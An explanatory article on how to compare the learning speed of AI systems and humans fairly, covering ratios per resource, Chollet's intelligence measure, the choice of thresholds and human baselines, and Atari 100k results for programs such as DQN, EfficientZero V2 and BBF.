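# Fair ways to compare how fast AI systems and humans learn

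## What it means to learn faster

One learner is faster than another if it uses less of some resource to reach the same level of skill. That resource can be calendar time, practice or computation. A learner can use little of one and a great deal of another, so researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same AI system learns faster than people, depending on which resource they measure. The comparison also depends on what each learner already knew, which is the hardest part to measure.

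In a common example, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. A 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes very different conclusions that people draw from this gap. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes appears to read it as a sign that much better learning algorithms exist and that someone will find them. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes it as a sign that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. The post argues that most of the gap has ordinary explanations, whose importance varies from case to case. One is that many comparisons unfairly set a person with years of experience against a program that starts with almost none. For driving, the post gives more weight to size. The program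 that fits in a car's computer is far smaller than a brain, and larger programs of this kind generally need less data.

### One ratio for each resource

A comparison of learning speed needs a skill and a threshold, the level of skill at which the counting stops. Without a threshold, the comparison measures how good the two learners became rather than how fast they learned. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or building in enough knowledge. A chess rating shows how well a program plays, but not whether it needed a thousand games or a hundred million to get there. Chollet therefore wants comparisons to fix a level that both learners can reach and measure what each used to reach it.

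For any one resource, the comparison comes down to a ratio:

R = (AI's cost to threshold) / (human's cost to threshold)

Both costs have to be in the same unit. If R is below 1, the AI system learned faster on that resource, and if R is above 1, the person did. There is a separate R for each resource, and no obvious way to merge them into one number. The bases of comparison are these:

- Wall-clock time is the calendar time from the start of learning to the threshold. A person's nights and days off count. A company that runs a thousand copies of a program side by side for an hour has used one hour.
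- Experience is the interactions or data that the learner receives. Researchers count it in steps, frames, games, hours of play or words, and their name for learning speed on this count is sample efficiency. Here the thousand copies do add up, to a thousand hours.
- Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the learner uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers can work this out for a training run. For a person, someone has to estimate it from what neuroscientists know about the brain.
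- Prior knowledge is whatever the learner brings to the task, from evolution, earlier life, earlier training, design or instructions. It usually gets no ratio of its own, but the other three are hard to interpret without a description of it.

Even two AI systems given the same amount of experience can take different amounts of time to learn. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two learning programs that each had a budget of 10 million steps of experience. One of them, Newt, also learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. The other, MR.Q, skips this and learns directly from the data. MR.Q reached high scores in less time because Newt's extra practice takes computing time. The paper's wider point is that programs like Newt often need this extra computing time to achieve their good sample efficiency.

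*KAN-Dreamer* (2025) gives a simple example of measuring time to a threshold. The standard DreamerV3 program took about 1.1 hours to reach a reward of 900, and one modified version took more than eight hours to level off.

Some researchers instead fix the resource and measure the skill. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, tests agents, AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own. It defines an agent's learning speed as the points the agent gains in two hours on 18 tasks where different models make similar first attempts. By that measure, the leading models' learning speed doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

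This is different from reaching a given score in half the time. Gains slow as a run goes on, so a modest lead in points can be a large lead in time. On the full set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and GPT-5.4 had 29.7, a lead of less than a third. But GPT-5.4 needed between ten and twelve hours to reach 39 points, though service interruptions may account for some of that time. R uses the fixed threshold.

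### Three ways an AI system learns

Nearly all the AI systems in these comparisons are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, an algorithm changes the weights during training whenever the network makes mistakes, so that the network does better on later examples. "Learning" can mean three different things for such a system, and the resources they require differ enormously.

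A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so whatever it can do at the end comes from the training and the design of the program. Many game-playing programs learn this way, through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions and receives a reward when things go well, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful actions more likely. Often the program learns through self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The program can then play as many games as the computers allow, without waiting for a human opponent. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, counts self-play among the methods that took chess and Go programs past the strongest human players.

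Language models start from random weights too. In pretraining, their first and largest training stage, they learn to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers can also train a pretrained model further, either on a large collection of radiological images, to use an example from Bengio and colleagues, or through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The weights change again, but from a useful starting point, and the new task needs far less data than pretraining did, though it can still need a lot by human standards. In a 2020 passage that *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes, Brown and colleagues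 wrote that a single language task requires thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while people can generally perform a new language task from a few examples or simple instructions.

The paper by Brown and colleagues also introduced in-context learning, in which the model learns from material in its current input and its weights don't change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with three English words and their French translations, followed by the word "cheese", for which the model is meant to supply "fromage". The three pairs indicate which task the user has in mind, but the model learned French in pretraining. So some of what is called in-context learning is closer to recalling a skill than to acquiring one.

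Longer runs provide better evidence of real learning. In one *EdgeBench* experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of 17 tasks for twelve hours without a break, keeping its files and all the feedback it had received. For comparison, the researchers split the twelve hours into six two-hour attempts, wiped everything between attempts, and kept the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. The restarts had six chances to get lucky, so the difference of about seven points is decent evidence that the agent was using what it had found out earlier in the run. It did this without any new training, using its input and the files it could reread.

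Of these, training from scratch is the least like a person picking up a new skill. No adult starts from anything resembling random weights, and probably no infant does either. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with some grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and space.

In-context learning seems closest to a person's first hour with a new game or tool. In both cases, the learner already has a lot of background knowledge, gets a few examples or a page of instructions, and improves quickly. The similarity weakens after that, because the model keeps what it learned only while the material stays in its input or in saved notes, while a person can usually still play the game a week later. Further training of a pretrained model is a better match for weeks of practice, because both leave a lasting change in the learner, though the training tends to take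 many more examples.

The LessWrong post applies this to driving. It treats a learner driver as a pretrained system, whose thirty hours in the car are further training after about two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Byrnes replied in the comments that he agrees the usual comparison is unfair, but that machines would still do worse in a fair one. He argued that no general learning algorithm available today could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive as well as a person from thirty hours of practice. If one existed, he reasoned, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did.

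The post's author answered that the computer in a car is too small for such a model, but also conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are probably missing. The analogy therefore gives the right starting point for the comparison but doesn't show that the two learners would do equally well from there.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI agent both learn the same new video game, and the threshold is winning half of one's matches against a fixed opponent. (The game and all the numbers are invented.) The person reaches the threshold after 20 hours of play over 10 days. The agent trains from scratch and needs 10,000 hours of play. Its developers run 1,000 copies at once, each at ten times real speed, so the training takes one hour.

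| Resource | Person | Agent | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 240 hours (10 days) | 1 hour | 1/240 |
| Experience | 20 hours of play | 10,000 hours of play | 500 |

The agent learns 240 times faster than the human by calendar time but 500 times slower by experience. Both figures are correct, but only the first depends on how many copies of the agent run at once. If 100 copies ran instead of 1,000 and training went equally well, the agent would take ten hours and be only 24 times faster by calendar time. It would still need the same amount of play, so the experience ratio would stay at 500. Calculating a compute ratio would also require the FLOP in the agent's training run and an estimate of the computation a human brain does in 20 hours of play, neither of which can be derived from the table.

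Suppose the person had already played other video games for 2,000 hours. The table would not change, because both of the person's counts begin when they first open the new game, yet those earlier games probably explain a good part of the result. Someone who had never held a controller might need 60 hours over 30 days. Compared with that person, the same agent with the same training would be 720 times faster by the calendar and only about 167 times slower by experience. A reader who saw only the ratios could not tell that they had changed because of the human's earlier gaming experience rather than the agent's learning.

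Adding the earlier hours to the person's total would lower R for experience from 500 to about 5, but 2,000 hours of racing games may teach very little about a puzzle game, and we can't tell from a count of hours how much carried over. Chollet's formula for intelligence accounts for prior knowledge by adding it to experience and dividing by the sum. He concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with sufficiently similar knowledge. According to the LessWrong post, most of the comparisons that produce shocking ratios between humans and AI systems are unfair in this respect.

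A claim that an AI system learns faster or slower than a person is incomplete unless it specifies the skill, the performance threshold, the resource being measured, and what each learner knew at the start.

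## Choosing the skill, the threshold and the people

A comparison has to start from a precise description of the skill, and "Go" is not precise enough. By 2019, programs could beat the best human players on the standard board, but most would have needed further training to play on a board of another size, where a human champion would still play well. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that people tend to assume a champion program is as adaptable as a human champion. If the skill is Go on boards of any size, the comparison has to count the program's extra training.

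### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet gives a formal definition that shows how much a complete comparison would have to include. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little a system needs in order to acquire new skills. The definition has four ingredients:

- Scope is the set of tasks under consideration.
- Priors are the part of the learner's prior knowledge that helps with a task.
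- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what was good enough in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The two training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on a test point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right.

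For learners that have to reach a threshold, the formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the threshold on a task and ω is the value someone places on reaching it. C is one possible course of training that gets the learner to the threshold, p(C) is its probability, and Σ sums over all such courses. GD, P and E stand for generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. A system therefore scores well if it reaches useful levels of skill on tasks that demand adaptation, starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information.

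Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and a learner's starting state already supplies 600 of them. Then P is 0.6. If training supplies the other 400 bits and the learner absorbs them at once, E is 0.4 and P + E is 1. A slower learner with the same start might need to see the same information three times before absorbing it. Its E would be 1.2 and its P + E 1.8, so with equal generalisation difficulty it would get a little over half as much credit for the task. E measures information, whereas the experience in R is measured in games or hours, including those that teach the learner nothing.

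Nobody can calculate the formula for a real learner. GD, P and E all depend on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find this length. For a person, the formula would also require a full description of the brain when training began. The thresholds and values are subjective, as Chollet says.

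For actual comparisons, he requires that both learners can reach the threshold, have similar prior knowledge and can learn the same tasks. He then considers the learner that needs less experience on average more intelligent. He allows that researchers could compare computation, energy or risk instead.

### How the threshold can pick the winner

In this invented example, a person and an AI agent learn a game with scores from 0 to 100.

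| Hours of play | Person's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 58 | 25 |
| 40 | 65 | 50 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 71 | 80 |
| 200 | 75 | 90 |
| 400 | 80 | 93 |

With a threshold of 50, the person needs 10 hours and the agent 40, so R for experience is 4. With a threshold of 70, both need 80 hours and R is 1. With a threshold of 80, the agent needs 100 hours and the person 400, so R is 1/4. A threshold of 90 gives no ratio, because the person hasn't reached it after 400 hours.

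The final scores, 93 and 80, show only which learner ended up better. The slope of the curve, in points per hour, depends on the hours chosen. Over the first ten hours, the person gains three points an hour and the agent gains one. Between hours 40 and 80, the agent gains half a point an hour and the person gains an eighth of a point.

Gains in points are also unfair to a learner who starts high. Someone who begins at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, however quickly they learn. Dividing the gain by the room available helps somewhat. A rise from 90 to 98 closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score, while a rise from 0 to 40 closes 40%. But the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first few. Comparing learners with similar first attempts, as *EdgeBench* does, reduces the problem. A learner who starts above the threshold needs no practice to reach it, which reflects earlier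 knowledge and doesn't measure learning.

Learning curves cross in real experiments too. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested several reinforcement learning programs in many small, randomly generated environments. The most elaborate program, MC-AIXI, scored highest when each run lasted 100,000 rounds. In shorter runs it ranked lower, while the simpler programs kept the same order relative to each other. The researchers tried to make MC-AIXI do equally well in short runs but failed. Their score adds up the rewards from the whole run, so a slow start lowers a program's score even if it ends up the strongest.

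Researchers who publish both curves let readers apply their own threshold. If researchers publish only a single ratio, it helps to know whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results.

### Which people to compare with

The human figure in R depends on who took part and how the researchers summarised their results. Novices are suitable for studying how quickly people learn something new, and professionals for studying whether AI could do a job. But professionals learned over many years and probably didn't count the hours.

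Using the best person tested as the baseline makes humans look much faster. Suppose the time people need to reach a threshold is spread evenly between 10 and 50 hours, so the median person needs 30. If 20 people are chosen at random, their times split that range into 21 gaps that are equal on average, so the fastest person needs about 10 + 40/21, or 11.9 hours. An agent that needs 20 hours is faster than the median person (R = 0.67) but slower than the best of the 20 (R = 1.7).

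The best result also depends on how many people the researchers test. In the same population, the best of 5 people takes 16.7 hours on average, and the best of 100 takes 10.4. Some of the fastest person's lead will be luck, so they would probably take longer on a second, similar game. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same statistic for humans and AI systems, such as the median person and the median training run.

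Leaving out people who give up has a similar effect. Suppose ten people try a game. Six reach the threshold, after 8, 10, 12, 20, 28 and 30 hours, and four quit. The median is 16 hours among those who finished, or 29 hours among all ten if the quitters count as slower than everyone else. The 20-hour agent is slower than the first median but faster than the second. Either choice could be reasonable, since a person who quits may have been unable to learn the game or simply bored.

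*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games for people and AI agents, uses the upper-median player among those who completed a level as its human baseline. AI GameStore, on which *VISTA* (2026) also reports scores, uses the median human score.

The human group can also be too weak. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) cites a study that compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers with doctors' answers to questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. Forum answers are a poor guide to what doctors can do in a clinic. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite error, "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. It argues that researchers examine AI results sceptically but rarely ask how the human equivalent was chosen and scored.

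Motivation and practice also matter. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend fair pay, a small pilot to check that people understand the task, and attention checks for online participants, who are easily distracted. They advise against testing members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task, and recommend publishing how much people's results varied. They note that one claim that an image classifier had beaten humans relied on a single human annotator.

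They also ran their own comparison of 134 people and an image-recognition program. Each learner saw five examples of each of five kinds of object, then one example of a sixth kind, and had to sort further objects into the six kinds. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that people couldn't use knowledge of real things. Blurred reminder images reduced how much people had to remember.

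On the hard trials, the program got 80% right for the kinds with five examples, and people got 72%. For the kind with one example, the program fell to 37%, while people still got 70%. Which learner did better depended on the number of examples. The researchers say the program's score fell because it handles uneven numbers of examples poorly, so a different program might have done better.

An accuracy threshold can make people look like slow learners if they often disagree with the answer key. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine AI benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most people would never reach a threshold of 90% correct on such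 a test. The nine benchmarks cover subjective matters such as morality and humour, so this is less of a worry for a game with a clear winner. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing AI systems with the whole spread of human answers, though they acknowledge that collecting that much human data is expensive.

Some of this advice appears in reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers also have to report differences between the human and AI tests, and justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the statistic they used for the model.

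### Giving both learners a fair test

A learner may know more than a test shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they expect things to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Someone learning a video game may likewise understand it after an hour and spend five more mastering the controller. The measured time to reach the threshold includes all six hours.

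Firestone suggests three ways to make such tests fairer. One is to put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the human eye. Another is to put the machine's limits on people. For example, some image-recognition programs label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people have to choose from the same labels, they agree with the program more often than chance would predict, even though its answers look absurd at first.

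Researchers can instead adapt the task to each learner. Earlier work had found that people suddenly fail to recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph once the patch shrinks past a critical size, while programs get worse gradually. But the researchers in that work had selected the patches using human tests. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) selected patches using the program's own responses, and the program then showed the same sudden drop.

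Testing conditions can also make comparisons with language models uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. The number of attempts matters too. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) scored both people and models on their first attempt at a set of puzzles, where other evaluations had allowed two or three.

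Some differences remain after such corrections. Firestone cites a 2018 experiment in which image-recognition networks had to learn whether two shapes were the same. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly better than chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the gap. This is good evidence of a real difference in learning, though only for networks of that design.

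### The limits of matching

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unequal: what each player perceives, what actions it can take and how fast, how much it has played, what recorded knowledge of the game it has, how much computing power it has, whether it gets tired or nervous, and how much common sense it brings. When two people compete, we usually treat most of these as part of their ability. We don't usually call it unfair when a chess player has studied more openings or stays calmer under pressure, but the same advantages in a machine can look like cheating.

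They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. Partial matching has no obvious stopping point. A human player allowed to use the machine's tables and search methods could end up passing on moves from the same program that is playing on the other side, while a machine denied everything that looks like mere calculation could not play at all.

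This is a strong objection to treating victory in a game as proof of human-level intelligence, which is the claim Canaan and colleagues mainly had in mind. It is much weaker when the question is narrower, such as how many hours of play each learner needs to reach a certain score. They also see value in imperfect contests, partly because once a milestone is reached, researchers tend to build systems that need less data or less human expertise.

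Firestone adds that identical conditions can make a comparison worse. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because each group values different things. Cowley and colleagues say that their controls improved the comparison but did not make people and program equivalent.

Researchers should choose which differences to remove based on the claim they want to test. A robot arm that presses the buttons would add little to a study of how quickly an agent learns strategy, but controlling the arm would be part of the skill in a study of how quickly a machine could learn a factory job.

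## Counting experience

People who call AI systems slow learners usually mean that the systems need too much experience. The unit used to count experience can by itself change R severalfold.

### From frames to hours

Atari games are the standard example. They are simple video games from the 1970s and 1980s, such as Pong and Breakout, and reinforcement learning researchers have tested programs on them for more than a decade. The console draws 60 frames a second. A program usually chooses an action once every four frames, and the action repeats until the next choice, so one agent step covers four frames. For a budget of 100,000 agent steps, the conversion is:

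100,000 steps × 4 frames per step = 400,000 frames

400,000 frames / 60 frames per second = 6,667 seconds, or about 1.85 hours

Papers use the word "step" inconsistently. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this budget as 400,000 environment steps, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes it as 100,000 environment steps. *NASDAQ* (2026) calls both figures time steps. Someone who mistook the 100,000 for frames would calculate 28 minutes of play instead of 111. In a comparison with a person who practised for two hours, they would then get an R of 0.23 instead of 0.93.

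Games, which researchers also call episodes, are harder to convert because their length depends on skill. Suppose a person and an agent each play 100 games, and each game ends when the player runs out of lives. The agent lasts 30 seconds on average and the person lasts five minutes. R is 1 if we count games but 1/10 if we count time, because the agent has played for 50 minutes and the person for 500.

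Counting decisions instead of hours can raise R. At four frames a step, an Atari agent makes 15 decisions a second. If a person makes about three (an invented figure), two hours of play contain 21,600 human decisions. For 100,000 agent steps, R is then 4.6 in decisions but 0.93 in hours.

Converting hours of speech into tokens requires a rate of speech and an average token length. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens if a token is three quarters of a word. A model that reads a million-word collection four times has processed four million words, but three million of them were repeats. Anyone comparing this with the number of words a child hears has to state whether they count the repeats.

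Hours of play are usually the best unit for video games, because the human and the AI system watch the same screen for the same length of time. If researchers also publish the frame rate, the number of frames per step and the average length of a game, readers can convert hours into other units.

### From 38 days to two hours

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Its neural network estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to, and the program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN played 200 million frames of each game, or about 926 hours. The human scores used for comparison came from a professional games tester, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the human's playing time as two hours.

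Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that pressing buttons at random gets 0 and matching the human tester gets 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that DQN's median score on a set of 26 games was 0.96, so it was about as good as the tester on a typical game. DQN had 926 hours of play, compared with two for the tester, which makes R for experience roughly 460. However, DQN probably passed the tester sooner on its best games and never caught up on its worst.

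In 2020, Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much tighter limit, now called Atari 100k. Each program gets 100,000 agent steps on each of those 26 games. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) says this is about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good. Kaiser and colleagues' program, SimPLe, beat the human score on only one game. In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to beat the human score on both the mean and the median within the limit, using one five-hundredth as much play as DQN.

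The table shows results under the limit. The figures for SimPLe and DreamerV3 come from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), and the last row shows the program from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning*.

| Program | Mean | Median | Games above the human score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2020) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.90 | 1.16 | 14 |
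| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

Atari 100k fixes the amount of play and measures skill, so EfficientZero V2's mean of 2.43 does not show that it learned 2.43 times as fast as the tester. The benchmark gives only a bound on R. If a program beats the tester's score within 1.85 hours, it needed less play than the tester did, and R is below 0.93. EfficientZero V2 did this on 15 games. On the other 11, R is higher, or undefined if the program would never reach the tester's score.

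Even so, on a typical game, R for experience fell from several hundred to below 1 in the six years after DQN, measured against the same kind of human baseline.

### The games behind the average

A mean score across games can be misleading. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human 30.5 and EfficientZero V2 400.1, for a normalised score of 13.8. In Private Eye, the human scores 69,571 and EfficientZero V2 about 100, for a normalised score of 0.001. The mean of the two normalised scores is 6.9, although the program learned almost nothing about Private Eye.

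The full set has the same problem. Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing together supply two thirds of EfficientZero V2's total, and the mean of the other 21 games is only about 1.1. (The scores that Wang and colleagues print for each game give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the averages they report.)

The median avoids the inflation but ignores how badly a program does on its worst games. Many recent papers use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) prefer it in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* because a few games, such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, are easy for programs to master and would otherwise dominate the average. The interquartile mean doesn't show on which games people still outscore programs, so the list of scores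 for each game is still the most useful thing a paper can publish.

On nine of the 26 games, the human score is higher than the score of any program Wang and colleagues compare. Several of the nine, including Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, involve navigating a maze. Others, such as Private Eye, award points rarely and only after a long series of correct actions. The programs' biggest wins are mostly in games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. Since 2021, the number of games in which the best programs beat the human score has barely changed, so their higher averages come more from larger margins in games that programs could already win than from new wins.

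### Which human scores the record uses

EfficientZero V2 still appears to hold the Atari 100k records for mean and median score in late 2026. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named it the state of the art in 2025. The August 2026 program in the last row of the table has the highest median and interquartile mean in its own paper, but that comparison does not include EfficientZero V2. The August program's interquartile mean is 1.07, while EfficientZero V2's is about 1.3 when calculated from its average score for each game. The two figures are only roughly comparable because papers normally pool individual runs.

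Wang and colleagues took their human scores from the EfficientZero paper. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the same values, credits them to the DQN researchers and says that DeepMind distributes them with its DQN code. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead credits its human scores to a later DeepMind paper. "Human level" on this benchmark means a fixed set of scores from a professional tester with about two hours of practice, not the median of a group, so the scores don't show how much people vary.

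The tester's scores are also far below what people can do with more practice. The average human world record is 1,230 when calculated with the same formula, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*. When researchers normalise by world records and cap each game's score, the median for LBC, one of the strongest agents, is about 65% of the record. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that the human figure in the formula can be either an average score or a best score, so "superhuman" can mean very different things.

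The tester is a better choice than record holders for comparing learning speed, because record holders may have practised for years. However, the tester's two hours of practice still don't account for what the tester already knew.

### Learning inside a model of the game

EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3 get so much out of two hours partly because most of their practice happens outside the game. Both learn a model of the game, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practise in it. In the Dreamer programs, training repeats these steps:

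1. The program plays the real game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. It trains the model on the stored experience. The model compresses each screen into a compact description, then learns to predict the next description and the reward from the current description and an action.
3. Starting from stored situations, the program generates imagined sequences of play. Wang and colleagues give their length in DreamerV3 as 15 steps, which they suspect is too long because the model's errors build up.
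4. One network learns to choose actions that lead to high reward in the imagined sequences. Another learns to estimate the reward still to come.
5. The program returns to the real game with better choices, and the new experience corrects the model.

EfficientZero V2 also uses its model to decide on each move:

1. It compresses the current screen and picks several candidate actions.
2. It tries the candidates inside the model, spends more of its search on the promising ones and estimates how much reward each would bring. This is a tree search, similar to the way a chess program looks ahead.
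3. It plays the best action in the real game and stores the result.
4. Training pulls the network that suggests actions towards the choices the search made. It also pulls the model's predictions towards the rewards and screens that actually followed.
5. The program goes back over old experience. Rewards from early in training reflect poor play, so it searches again from the stored situations with its current model and learns from the new estimates. Because the model is unreliable at first, the program relies on real rewards early in training and for recent experience.

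In tests on simulated robots, EfficientZero V2 used 32 imagined states for each decision. At that rate, 100,000 decisions would involve 3.2 million imagined states, not counting any reuse of past experience.

Programs without a model of the game also reuse experience. DQN kept a store of past moments and trained on random samples from it. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched off this reuse, according to Google Research.

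### Whether imagined experience counts

Steven Byrnes objects to leaving out simulated practice when comparing AI systems with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which he says trained on 40 million games of self-play. Byrnes would find it interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", but he would still consider the 40 million games very important for understanding how it learns.

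Byrnes also argues that rehearsal works differently in people. Someone playing chess in their head pays little attention to the world, so the rehearsal takes the place of outside experience. A program can pause the game, practise for as long as its developers can afford, and resume where it left off. Byrnes accepts that these methods are valuable to engineers who have plenty of computing power and little data, but he considers them somewhat irrelevant to how people and current AI systems differ.

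A commenter suggested to Byrnes that people may rehearse far more than they notice, with most mental simulation happening unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes did not find this plausible. Some evidence for fast rehearsal comes from rats. Hippocampal cells that fire in sequence as a rat runs through a maze can fire in the same order again, many times faster, while the rat rests or sleeps. Rehearsal during sleep wouldn't compete with attention to the world, which weakens part of Byrnes's argument. But the rat evidence doesn't show that people imagine anywhere near millions of moves after two hours of play.

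Replayed experience isn't equivalent to new experience either. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* varied how often a program retrained on stored experience in four Atari games, from one update per agent step to eight. In Bank Heist, more reuse kept helping. In Alien and Amidar, four updates worked better than fewer, but eight sometimes hurt performance. In Breakout, the program did best with little reuse. The paper suggests that heavy reuse makes the network fit recent experience too closely.

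Whether imagined practice should count depends on the claim. If a robot's joints wear out with practice, the number of real attempts matters most, because imagined attempts don't wear them out. If the claim is that a program, without extra work, learns as much from an hour of play as a human brain does, the comparison needs to account for the imagined practice.

### Two counts instead of one

The simplest solution is to report outside experience and internal updates separately. Outside experience is everything the learner receives from the real game or task. Internal updates are the changes it makes to its weights, whether it learns from new, stored or imagined experience. Researchers already publish most of the figures this requires. Feigenbaum and colleagues define the replay ratio as the number of updates per agent step. They give it as 0.25 for DQN and 8 for BBF, the program from *Bigger,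 Better, Faster*, which has no model of the game but reuses its experience heavily.

| | DQN | BBF | DQN divided by BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps per game | 50 million | 100,000 | 500 |
| Hours of play per game | 926 | 1.85 | 500 |
| Updates per step | 0.25 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Total updates | 12.5 million | 800,000 | 16 |

BBF needed 500 times less play than DQN but only about 16 times fewer updates. If each update draws on 32 stored steps, BBF trains on each step 256 times on average, compared with eight times for DQN. BBF's network is also much larger, so each update takes more computation.

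Cutting the updates lowers BBF's score even when the amount of play stays the same. BBF's interquartile mean is about 1.05 in the August 2026 comparison, but it was 0.84 in the runs by Feigenbaum and colleagues, who could run only two updates per step. Some of the difference may come from other details of the two sets of runs. They then raised the score to 0.96 by training five BBF networks together, with the same 100,000 steps but about eight times the computing time.

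Imagined steps should be reported separately, because an update count doesn't show how much searching a program did before each move. Play in trial runs should count too. *Reason to Play* (2026) used EfficientZero V2 as a baseline alongside people learning new games. The researchers tried many settings for each game, and the final run's total would leave out the experience used in those trials.

Researchers can count only a person's outside experience. They can time how long someone plays, but they can't count the changes in the player's brain or how often the player mentally goes over a level. R for experience should therefore use outside experience for both learners, with the program's internal work reported next to it.

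### Chosen and given experience

A learner can get more from an hour of experience by choosing what happens in it. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,024 settings. It is off at low settings and on from some point upwards, and the task is to find the lowest setting that turns it on. A learner who can choose which settings to try starts in the middle, halves the remaining range each time and finishes in 10 tries. A learner who sees randomly chosen settings needs about 1,500 examples on average to see both the lowest setting that works and the one just below it. If the AI system received the random examples and the human chose, R would be about 150, even though both reason equally well.

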